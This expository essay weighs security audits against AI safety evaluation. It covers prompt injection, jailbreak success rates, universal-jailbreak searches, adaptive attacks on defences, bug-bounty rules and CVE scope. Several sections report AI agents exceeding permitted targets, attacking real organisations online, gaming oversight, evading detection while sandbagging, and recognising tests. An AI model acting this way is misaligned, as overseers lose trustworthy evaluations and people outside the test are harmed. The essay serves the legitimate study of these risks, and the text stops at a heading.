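In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. Many security professionals assume that a fix like the one for SQL injection will also stop prompt injection. In a database, commands and data are different things, and the fix enforces the difference. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritize the recruiter's request, or scan for suspicious phrases, but all of these try to add a distinction that the underlying technology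 does not have.

David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program with more privileges than they have into using those privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof. Resilient Cyber, by contrast, presents SQL injection as another class of flaw that the industry learned to reduce but not always to eliminate. The two views are compatible up to a point. SQL injection persists because developers still forget to use parameterised queries, but they can make any particular database command immune to it, and nobody knows how to do that for a prompt.

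The advice that follows, like OWASP's, is mostly about limiting damage. David C tells designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow, and to put non-AI restrictions on those tools. One simple rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have only a person's privileges while it reads material from that person. A model reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the company's files. Logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an injection. Buyers should distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely, and a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

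These restrictions are much better suited to an audit than the model is. The customer owns them, and a tester can instruct the model to open a forbidden file and confirm that the attempt fails every time.

### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, goes beyond prompt injection and argues mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The paper, which appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

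The proof starts with the set of prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding something harmless to the front, such as a question about the weather followed by "Ignore this". The proof also uses a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if given a valid proof. Vassilev then picks a large number, n, and considers this statement about a forbidden prompt x: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

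There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program has a fixed length, apart from the roughly log₂ n bits it needs to store n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. But it would output a prompt that no program of n bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

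The theorem alone does not prove Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that could produce a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop all jailbreaks, and the theorem would still be true of it.

When NIST announced the paper in June 2026, it also gave a more intuitive reason: people can hide harmful intent in practically limitless phrasings, while the rules remain finite. Having finite rules can't be the whole problem, because a parameterised query is a finite rule that handles every possible input. Filtering is harder because it depends on what a request means, and ordinary requests have to get through. This is a good reason to expect jailbreaks to continue, but it is an argument from experience.

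The main version of the proof assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. A second version accounts for the limited text that real models can take in, and assumes that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts. This version is weaker because, in one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker does not confirm the statement, but failing to confirm a false statement is not a mistake. Vassilev also uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that a system processes acceptable prompts and blocks the rest, so the proof has no bearing on whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

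The theorem also doesn't help anyone fill in the likelihood column of a risk register. It gives no success rate, no estimate of how long an attacker would have to search and no method of finding a working prompt, as Vassilev acknowledges. Resilient Cyber cites it as proof that jailbreaks are permanent, and warns that a vendor offering a jailbreak-proof model is selling something that cannot exist. The warning is sensible, but David C's reasoning supports it better than the theorem does.

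Vassilev's practical recommendations don't depend on the theorem either. Developers should keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails as they find them, and plan to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. The effect of account bans suggests how this might work and how much depends on the attacker's budget.

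### What the control frameworks cover

Auditors rarely invent their own criteria, so it matters how published frameworks treat models. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a version of it adapted to one kind of system. NIST has been working on overlays for AI since 2025. The project took its current title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

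The plan includes overlays for language model assistants and for agents, but so far the project page lists only a concept paper and the outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. In that outline, NIST (2026) expected to finish the whole series in 2027. Even then, the series may not include a control for a chatbot's refusals, because each entry in the outline takes an existing control, such as giving users and software no more access than they need, and explains how to apply it to AI. The candidates include input validation, output filtering, control over configuration changes and continuous monitoring. A classifier could count as output filtering, but refusal training has no obvious place.

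The overlays also aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. A company's chatbot might explain to a stranger how to make a poison without compromising any of these.

In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) adapt another NIST publication, which lists the outcomes a security programme should achieve. They describe the behaviour of AI systems as more opaque and "harder to predict" than that of other computer systems, and say some weaknesses are hard to remove because they are inherent to the model. They cover only cybersecurity. Their draft has since become NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, and NIST is still reviewing comments on it.

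The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains and indicates who is responsible for each, such as the model provider or the customer. This is useful for the owner item, but the matrix doesn't give customers a way to test a control that belongs to the model provider.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate means that an outside auditor found that the company has a working system for assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and reviewing the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach. Khlaaf warns that people often confuse this kind of risk management with assessing the risks of a particular system. A company could sell two models under the same certificate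 even if one refuses far less reliably than the other.

### Safety cases

Some developers are turning to safety cases, a format used in aviation and nuclear power. The developer states a claim about risk, for instance that a model in training cannot reach the internet, and argues from evidence that it is true. The developer has to explain why the evidence as a whole shows that the system is safe, whereas an auditor with a checklist can pass every item without considering that question.

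OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour.

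OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of protection for each stage of a model's life. Researchers keep a new model in a sealed environment. When staff begin to use it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, further safeguards protect against misuse and misalignment.

Some of these measures are controls in the full sense. For example, an auditor could test the sealed environment by trying to reach an outside server from within it. Alignment tests, however, show only how the model behaved in the situations the testers set up. A safety case that relies on them has to explain why the model would behave the same way elsewhere. That explanation is the hardest part of the argument, and a checklist leaves it out. A sceptical outsider should read it, since at present the developer is making the case for its own model.

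### What a passed audit shows

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. An auditor checks the records of every model update in the past year and finds that each time the vendor ran its safety tests and a manager signed off on the results. The auditor correctly passes the control. A month later, the bank connects the assistant to its payment system. Nobody has broken a procedure or updated the model, but nobody has tested how the model behaves when it can move money, and the audit report doesn't cover this. The report shows that the vendor followed its process for past updates, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast of how the model will behave in new situations.

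Khlaaf suggests borrowing a practice from engineers of self-driving cars, who define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities similarly approve particular aircraft designs, not aircraft in general. An audit report on a model could specify the version, connected tools, kinds of user and test dates, and lapse when any of them changed. Developers release general-purpose assistants without such a boundary, which Khlaaf thinks makes their overall safety impossible to assess in practice.

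The bank could let the assistant prepare payments but have the payment system reject any that an employee hasn't approved. The risk register would list that approval as the control, and an auditor could test it in an afternoon. The notes would mention the model's training and filters, which should reduce the number of bad payments the employee has to catch.

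## What counts as evidence that a model is safe?

A model's behaviour is harder to test than a payment approval. Security teams and alignment researchers both test models, but they look for different things and find different results convincing.

### One working attack, or a rate

In a penetration test, a company hires a small team to break into its systems, usually within a fixed number of days. Suppose the testers find a forgotten web server that still accepts its default password, and reach the customer database from there. Their report lists the steps so that the company's engineers can repeat them, fix the server and confirm that the steps no longer work. The finding is valid even if the testers tried and failed to break into forty other servers, because a thief needs only one way in.

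An alignment evaluation works like a survey. Researchers send a model many prompts, often several times each because the answers vary, and a grader, usually another model, marks each answer as acceptable or not. The result is a rate. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers only want to know whether a tendency exists, a few clear examples may be enough.

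The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the grader counts as successful, so Astra's rate on those tests was 8.5%. If one prompt in a set of 1,000 gets through, the rate is 0.1%. A developer comparing two versions of a model would probably ignore that prompt, but a penetration tester would report it because an attacker could reuse it.

How much a rare failure matters depends on what the prompt unlocks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work with the leading AI companies, Davies contrasts a single toxic remark with a universal jailbreak, which is more like a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information out of a model. A universal jailbreak that appears once in a test set of 1,000 attempts adds only 0.1% to the average attack success rate, but it could give an attacker nearly everything the safeguards were meant to withhold.

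Success rates also differ in what they count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives an average for indirect prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For jailbreaks by attackers who adapt during a conversation, the card gives a worst-case figure, in which the model passes only if it resists every one of a given number of attempts. A security team will usually want the worst-case figure. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so the results don't measure the product's failure rate.

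Security professionals and safety researchers have little to disagree about when an attack's success rate is high enough. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported jailbreak success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. One of the jailbreaks was already public and had worked on the previous version of the model.

### A thousand tests without a failure

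Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 tests. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of passing them all. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this bound. Over a million uses, a 0.3% bound allows up to 3,000 failures. The true number could be 2,000 or none, since the test results are consistent with both.

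| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. If a developer writes 20 prompts and has a program reword each one 50 times, the 1,000 tests may carry little more information than the original 20. With only 20 independent tests, the upper bound would be about 14%.

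It also assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. This is reasonable for a bank that tests its assistant on a sample of real customers' questions and wants to know how it will treat next month's customers. An attacker, however, looks for inputs the testers didn't think of, and the 0.3% doesn't limit how often those will work.

In *Security practices in AI development*, Petr Spelda and Vit Stritecky argue that predicting a model's future answers from a sample of its answers has the same weakness as an old method in software testing. A program that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2^30 possible paths, more than a billion, and nobody can test them all. To infer the program's reliability from the tested paths, an engineer has to assume something about how errors are distributed among the others, and that distribution is unknown. Spelda and Stritecky consider the weakness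 worse for deceptive models and for poisoned ones like those in *Sleeper Agents*.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how far test results can fall short as evidence of safety by examining 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, usually in tests against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated method.

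The team instead chose an attack to suit each defence. In its automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results, and used the scores to propose better prompts. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that relied on extra wording in the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detectors still let through 71% of attacks.

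The low figure comes from a fixed set of attacks that each get one try, while the high figure comes from an adaptive search that can keep rewriting its prompt and counts as a success if it eventually finds one that works. The difference therefore does not mean that the average attack became 95 times more effective. The adaptive figure is still more relevant to a security team, because real attackers also rewrite prompts that fail.

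Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker a great deal of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's own confidence scores, which customers of a commercial service might not see. This follows a convention from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has ample resources. They tested whether a defence works at all and did not study how hard it is to break. But a security manager may be content with a defence that makes attacks too expensive for most criminals. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they still recommend detectors as a limited layer that stops unsophisticated attacks.

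Security professionals think the people who propose a new defence should try as hard as they can to break it. If they fail, they can report only that they couldn't break it. Penetration testers are used to this, because a report with no findings means only that one team found nothing in the time it had.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks in four leading models in July 2026. They did this for FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models for developers before release. They combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red teamer designed the other 500.

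The team tested each attack with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where fewer than half succeeded. It then tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and then on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

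This design combines the standards of both fields. An attack must succeed at a high rate to count, but one such attack is enough to show that the safeguards need work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
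| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This amount is a statistical lower bound and applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random.

The differences between models are too large to be chance, but finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 random attacks were representative of these combinations, finding no universal jailbreak among them leaves an upper bound of 0.3%, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The failure of all 500 expert attacks suggests that the real number is far smaller. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Nasr and colleagues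 used to break most of the 12 defences they tested.

At least one universal jailbreak existed for GPT-5.6 Sol. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and also worked on the leaderboard, so this does not reflect badly on the leaderboard. OpenAI also reported using more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

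The automated graders also made mistakes. When Timm and colleagues labelled 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and not counted as universal, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. But the team checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct, so some of the instructions counted as successful might not work.

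Timm and colleagues present the leaderboard as a minimal standard, which an insecure model may still pass. A model that fails can be broken with techniques that other developers already know how to stop.

### Measuring effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. A buyer who required a model that experts could not break would have had to reject all of those systems.

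AISI measures how long its experts take to break a system's safeguards, as well as whether they can. In tests of two systems released six months apart, they broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times the effort. These times are more useful than knowing only that both were broken, particularly for a team worried about amateurs.

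Safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest, and AISI usually found it much easier to get models to comply with other kinds of harmful request. A buyer also cannot assume that a more capable model is safer. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Effort figures can also go out of date quickly. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reported that an automated attack had beaten an Anthropic classifier system. Human red teamers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking that system, with only one fully successful attack. Their testing was good evidence about manual attacks but rather poor evidence about automated methods that did not yet exist.

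### The dispute over public red teaming

Nearly 500 people tested AI models at the 2024 meeting of DEF CON, the world's largest hacker conference, and even newcomers found vulnerabilities. The conference's report, the *Hackers' Almanack*, published in February 2025, strongly criticized red teaming as a way to secure AI. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* quotes Sven Cattell, who leads DEF CON's AI Village, as saying that "public red teaming an AI model is not possible" because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented and the evaluations in it are inadequate.

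A penetration tester who reads a customer database knows that the company didn't want strangers reading it. But someone who persuades a chatbot to write a gruesome story often can't tell whether they have broken a safeguard or used the product as intended. Without a statement of what the model should do, 500 people can produce a long list of odd outputs without agreeing on which are faults.

People who run red teaming exercises give a more favourable account, although they mostly describe a different kind of exercise. OpenAI says that when AISI tested its products between May and August 2025, AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested again. The two met about once a week. AISI's testers also used knowledge of how the system was designed. They had much of the information that Cattell says is missing, and OpenAI was ready to fix what they found. AISI says that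 in its experience, repeatedly trying to break safeguards is the best way to develop strong ones.

Nasr and colleagues defend human testers with results from their own competition. On a selected set of tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. This comparison somewhat favours the humans because it pools the efforts of a large group. The team also recommends giving testers details of the defences they face. That would answer part of Cattell's objection, but a tester who knows how a filter works may still not know what it is supposed to block.

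The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Red teaming clearly finds flaws, but Cattell's criticism applies most strongly when a company holds a public event and then presents it as evidence that the model is safe. The *Almanack* called for a standard way to record flaws in AI systems, modelled on CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that finding and fixing those flaws would not depend on occasional audits.

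Spelda and Stritecky ask why anybody accepted the safety claims, given that neither training on human preferences nor red teaming can guarantee safety. They argue that people accepted the claims mostly because of the security practices built around these tools: repeated rounds of testing and retraining, and public announcements of research programmes to deal with the remaining problems. They borrow the idea from research on migration and terrorism, which examines how the routines of managing a risk help officials make claims about security.

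The argument explains why the phrase "extensively red-teamed" can reassure people who don't know what the testers tried. But it is an interpretation and doesn't measure what persuaded regulators or customers. It also applies better to a company's announcement that it takes safety seriously, which is hard to disprove, than to a published success rate, which AISI or FAR.AI can check and sometimes contradict.

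### When a model recognises the test

Penetration testers don't worry that a web server will detect a test and behave better because of it. The closest parallel in security is malware that checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine and does nothing if it is. Someone wrote that check deliberately, and an analyst can look for it in the code.

Language models can notice signs of a test, such as an oddly convenient password or a company that doesn't seem to exist, and may then behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Safety tests assume that a model behaves in the test much as it does in use, and evaluation awareness can make this assumption false even when no attacker is involved.

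OpenAI's system card for Astra calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored when it should be working on the task. Researchers detect metagaming by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

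After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra's score could mean that it learned to respect limits, or that it recognised the kind of situation in which OpenAI was checking. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the tests' limitations and said that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

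A model's chain of thought can reveal only what the model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to sandbag, meaning to do badly on a test without getting caught, it escaped detection. If a future model mentioned tests less often, it might be noticing them less, or only writing about them less. In its 2025 report, AISI said that nobody had yet caught a model sandbagging without instructions to do so, but that monitors have trouble telling sandbagging from honest mistakes.

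One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Real tasks should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, but a bank can learn little from these coding tasks about how the model will handle customers' payments. Hiding the test environment is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sealed environment with countermeasures, and the agent still worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff.

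A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for an exercise, in which case it may do things it would otherwise avoid. In July 2026, agents in an AISI cybersecurity test acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

### How each standard misleads the other field

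Vulnerability handlers expect to be able to reproduce a reported problem, which is hard when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file without permission in one task out of 1,000. A handler who runs the reported task ten times has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report. If customers give the agent a million tasks a month, it will delete about 1,000 files a month without permission. The handler therefore needs to know how often the researchers saw the behaviour and in how many runs.

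Alignment researchers can make the reverse error by presenting an average as evidence of security. Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, so about one in 480 succeeded. That rate is a large improvement on Sol's, and comparing the two models this way is fair. But the average is poor evidence of security because a criminal who finds an attack that works will keep using it instead of the ones that fail.

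A measured rate also depends on the test as much as on the model. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, "though absolute rates remain low". In the test two months later, Sol exceeded its limits 48% of the time. That test used difficult or impossible tasks and no production safeguards, so both statements can be true. A security team that copied "low" into its risk register would have underestimated the risk from an agent that often gets stuck.

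The same test results can be both a measurement and a security incident. AISI ran the July test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The 8% pools all the models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so the figure doesn't describe any particular model. A researcher would want many more runs of each model before comparing them. AISI's security staff did not need more runs before acting, and they contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

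## Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

When a researcher reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide whether it counts as a vulnerability. If it does, the report may lead to a CVE number, a reward and a place in the queue for fixes. Otherwise, the developer may send it to a safety team or close it. Companies make this decision with rules that predate chatbots, and they apply those rules differently.

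### What the CVE rules cover

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

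A jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions doesn't fit the first half of the definition well, because nobody has read another person's data or tampered with anything, and the service is still running. The second half seems to fit better. A developer who announces that a model will refuse such requests has stated a policy, though people disagree about whether it is a security policy.

Many of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, called CNAs, are suppliers that cover their own products, and they usually get the first chance to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, the other CNAs should agree, so a developer that wanted to assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks of its own models would probably meet little resistance. OpenAI is a CNA, and its November 2025 assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers technical flaws that could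 compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data. The policy treats model safety separately.

One CVE rule weighs against counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, because it says that getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally qualify. A criminal who rewrites a virus until a scanner misses it has not found a flaw in the scanner, because everyone knows that scanners miss things. The rule makes exceptions for detection techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific flaws in their implementation. If a classifier misjudged a dangerous request because the user presented it as fiction, that would be an ordinary miss. But if a programming error made the software skip the classifier for any request over a certain length, the error would be a vulnerability, even if both routes led to the same forbidden text.

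The rule on physical attacks gives some support to counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, because under it a supplier's promises can change what counts. A device's exposure to physical attack is not normally a vulnerability, but it can become one if the supplier claims to defend against such attacks, for instance by having the device erase its data after several failed logins. The comparison is imperfect, since the promise about the device protects its owner's data, while a model's refusals mostly protect people who have never used it.

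### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA, which handles vulnerability reports for its own software, thinks CVEs should almost never be assigned to models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. On this view, the exploitable weakness is in that software. For example, an application may fail to check who is making a request, or a framework may run malicious code hidden in a model file.

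NVIDIA proposes two tests for a model CVE:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA almost always answers no to both questions. A jailbroken model is still applying its parameters as trained. Every model is open to some attack of this kind, so assigning a vulnerability number would add no information.

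NVIDIA supports this with a comparison to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker cannot see a database's records but can ask it yes-or-no questions through a badly written website, such as whether the first letter of a password comes after M. With enough questions, the attacker can work out the whole password, even though the database has worked as designed. The fault lies with the website, which passed the attacker's text to the database as a query.

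The comparison fits an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can also open company files, because whoever built the application gave it that access. It fits less well when someone jailbreaks an AI developer's own chatbot, because AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and advertise the result, while database companies make no such promise about their products. The website's programmer also has a complete fix, but none exists for prompts, so NVIDIA's advice that the application should detect or limit hostile prompts is much harder to follow.

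NVIDIA's first test depends on the word "intended". If a model's intended function is to turn input into output using its trained weights, the model can never fail, whatever it writes. If the function includes refusing, every jailbreak is a failure, though perhaps not one that violates a security property. The second test is more useful, and some jailbreaks might pass it, because a particular jailbreak can be specific to one model even though all models are susceptible to jailbreaks. FAR.AI's random search, for instance, found universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 but none against Fable 5.

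NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for deliberately poisoned weights. A backdoored file is a distinct object, the backdoor is reproducible, and a CVE number would let users identify the file to delete. The CVE rules also let a CNA treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. NVIDIA still thinks checking where a model came from would often handle the problem better.

NVIDIA's exception is hard to reconcile with the second test. Suppose ordinary training leaves one version of a model writing insecure code whenever a customer mentions a particular programming library. That behavior is as reproducible as a backdoor and as specific to one file, and a customer would want to know about it for the same reasons. But the exception doesn't cover it, because nobody put it there on purpose.

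### The case for calling it a vulnerability

The opposing case is that a jailbreak looks like familiar work to a vulnerability handler, because the developer promised a behaviour, an adversary broke it, and the developer can ship a fix. Suppose someone finds a prompt that reliably gets dangerous biology help from Fable 5 despite its safeguards. Anthropic can adjust a classifier and protect every customer at once, without asking them to install anything.

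Another argument, which *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes without wholly adopting, is based on outcomes. If a command leaks private data, it exploits a vulnerability, whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection. This is a good reason to count prompt injection as exploiting a vulnerability when it causes a leak. Extending the argument to jailbreaks requires treating dangerous knowledge as something the system was keeping confidential. There is some basis for this, since the developer is trying to keep certain information from certain people. But confidentiality usually protects somebody's secrets, and much of a model's knowledge came from public sources.

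A second difficulty is that the promise may be vague, which makes it hard for a handler to rule on a breach. Cattell's complaint about fragmented documentation applies here too. Piao and colleagues also point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling in abusive text, and they suggest that AI may be new in that people expect the product to prevent harm. But developers have encouraged this expectation, and some have made it part of their case for releasing their models, so they can hardly call it unreasonable when a researcher holds them to it.

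The weakest part of the case for calling a jailbreak a vulnerability is the claim that it can be fixed. A developer can nearly always block the reported prompt, but may have no way to block the many prompts like it.

### Where Microsoft, Google and OpenAI draw the line

Microsoft publishes a "bug bar", a set of thresholds for deciding which reports count as vulnerabilities and how serious they are. In its version for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect on other people. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, it is Important. Microsoft does not count extracting the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, as a vulnerability.

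Microsoft treats reports of harmful content differently, deciding only whether they are in scope for investigation and assigning no severity. It considers how detailed the answer is and whether the information was already available. Microsoft can therefore investigate a jailbreak that reveals non-public information about chemical weapons without classifying it as a vulnerability. Its list of content issues also includes unfair treatment of particular groups, so people can report biased answers too.

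In October 2025, Google set up a separate reward programme for its AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google asks people to report these through the products themselves, because it considers a reward programme the wrong way to handle problems with content. The top reward of $20,000 is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. An attacker could well use an injected prompt to do that, and Google would presumably pay for a report of such an attack, but not for a report that the same technique only makes Gemini say something strange.

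OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, in addition to its existing bounty for security flaws. The new programme accepts abuse and safety risks that don't meet the definition of a vulnerability, but it excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only make the model rude or get it to repeat what a search engine would find. It runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy.

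OpenAI treats third-party prompt injection as in scope if the attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time. The rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would worry a customer. For example, if an injection works 10% of the time and an attacker emails it to 100 employees whose agents read the message, it should hijack about ten agents.

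The threshold is also hard to apply to borderline reports. Suppose an injection works half the time and OpenAI's staff try it ten times. They have about a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes and wrongly concluding that it misses the threshold. Security teams don't usually set such a threshold for other bugs. They accept reports of flaws that depend on lucky timing and work once in thousands of tries, because an attacker can automate the tries.

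All three companies care most about harm to another user. Anthropic, by contrast, has extended its bug bounty to its model's safeguards. Piao and colleagues quote its policy as actively seeking reports on model safety.

### What 264 vendors accept

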